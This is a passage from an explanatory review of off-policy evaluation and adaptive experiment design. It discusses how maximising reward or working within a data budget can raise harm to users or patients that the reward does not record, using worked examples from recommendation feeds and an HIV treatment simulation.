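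Reward and accuracy also conflict when the aim is to measure every option. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) points out that giving everyone the best option provides no data on the others. To estimate both streaming rates equally well, the platform has to show each programme to half its viewers, which earns 0.50 streams per viewer. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) formalises the same conflict for choices that combine several options. It finds that more detailed feedback eases the conflict, mainly by making the estimates more accurate.

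A firm can also make an ordinary A/B test more accurate without changing what anyone sees. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) applies the importance weights for comparing two policies to the test's own records, so actions that both policies take equally often no longer add noise.

In Wan and colleagues' three-action example, the method cuts the variance of an even A/B test by 82% if all three rewards have the same average and spread. The test then needs less than a fifth as many users, so fewer people see the worse policy. The method requires both policies' action probabilities, and it doesn't reduce variance if the policies never take the same action.

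### Harm that the reward does not record

A logging policy that earns more reward can still do more harm. According to the covariance formula above, harm rises whenever the more rewarding actions tend to be more harmful. The shop's best logging policy yields slightly more sales than the target policy, but also raises lost subscribers from 50 to about 51.5 per 1,000 visitors.

The effect can be larger on a social network that counts engagement as reward. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Stanford (2026) describes a newer study of X, formerly Twitter, in which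 better predictions of users' behaviour moved the feed further from their stated values.

Suppose 16% of users engage with a hostile post and 4% with a calm one, and the target policy shows each half the time. The square roots of these rates are 0.4 and 0.2, so the most accurate logging policy shows the hostile post two-thirds of the time. Engagement rises from 10% to 12%, and exposure to the hostile post rises from 50% to 67%. A limit on lost engagement would not prevent the added exposure. The firm would have to measure and limit the harm separately, as Mukherjee and colleagues do with a safety signal.

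### A budget for buying data

A limit on spending does not limit harm either, although papers on safety and papers on data collection budgets both use the word "cost". In *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, Biswas and Zhu (2026) consider an organisation with a fixed budget that can buy records from several existing logging policies, each with a known price per record. The organisation can choose how many records to buy from each policy, but it cannot change the policies.

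Adaptive Greedy chooses one record at a time. It estimates how much a record from each logging policy would reduce the variance of the estimates for the target policies, giving most weight to the target policies with the least accurate estimates. It divides each reduction by the record's price, buys a record from the logging policy with the highest ratio, and repeats until the budget is spent. Because the estimator is doubly robust, the algorithm buys more records where rewards are noisy than where they are high.

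Their simulations had five logging policies, one of which chose almost at random. When its records cost 16 each, the best plan bought none of them. In another simulation with the same logging and target policies but different prices, its records cost 2 each and made up 74% of the best plan. Any harm per record from showing people near-random choices would have been the same in both simulations, but it was not a factor in choosing either plan.

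With a budget of 24,000, the algorithm's largest typical error was within about 2% of that of a plan based on the rewards' true averages and variances. It was 42% to 51% lower than with records from the cheapest policy alone.

Biswas and Zhu also ran a simulation based on data from 2,139 patients in a trial of four HIV treatments. They invented the logging policies and prices. The best plan took 81% of its records from the cheapest policy. It took none from the policy that chose evenly among the treatments, because that policy's broad coverage did not justify its price. In a real trial, each record would represent a patient, and a budget like this would not limit how many received a less effective treatment.

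A cap on total expected harm would have the same mathematical form as the budget, with expected harm per record in place of price. But a seller can state a price in advance, while the buyer has to estimate the harm, perhaps from the data it wants to buy. Also, if the price of near-random records halves, the same budget can buy twice as many of them, but a cap on harm still allows only the original number.
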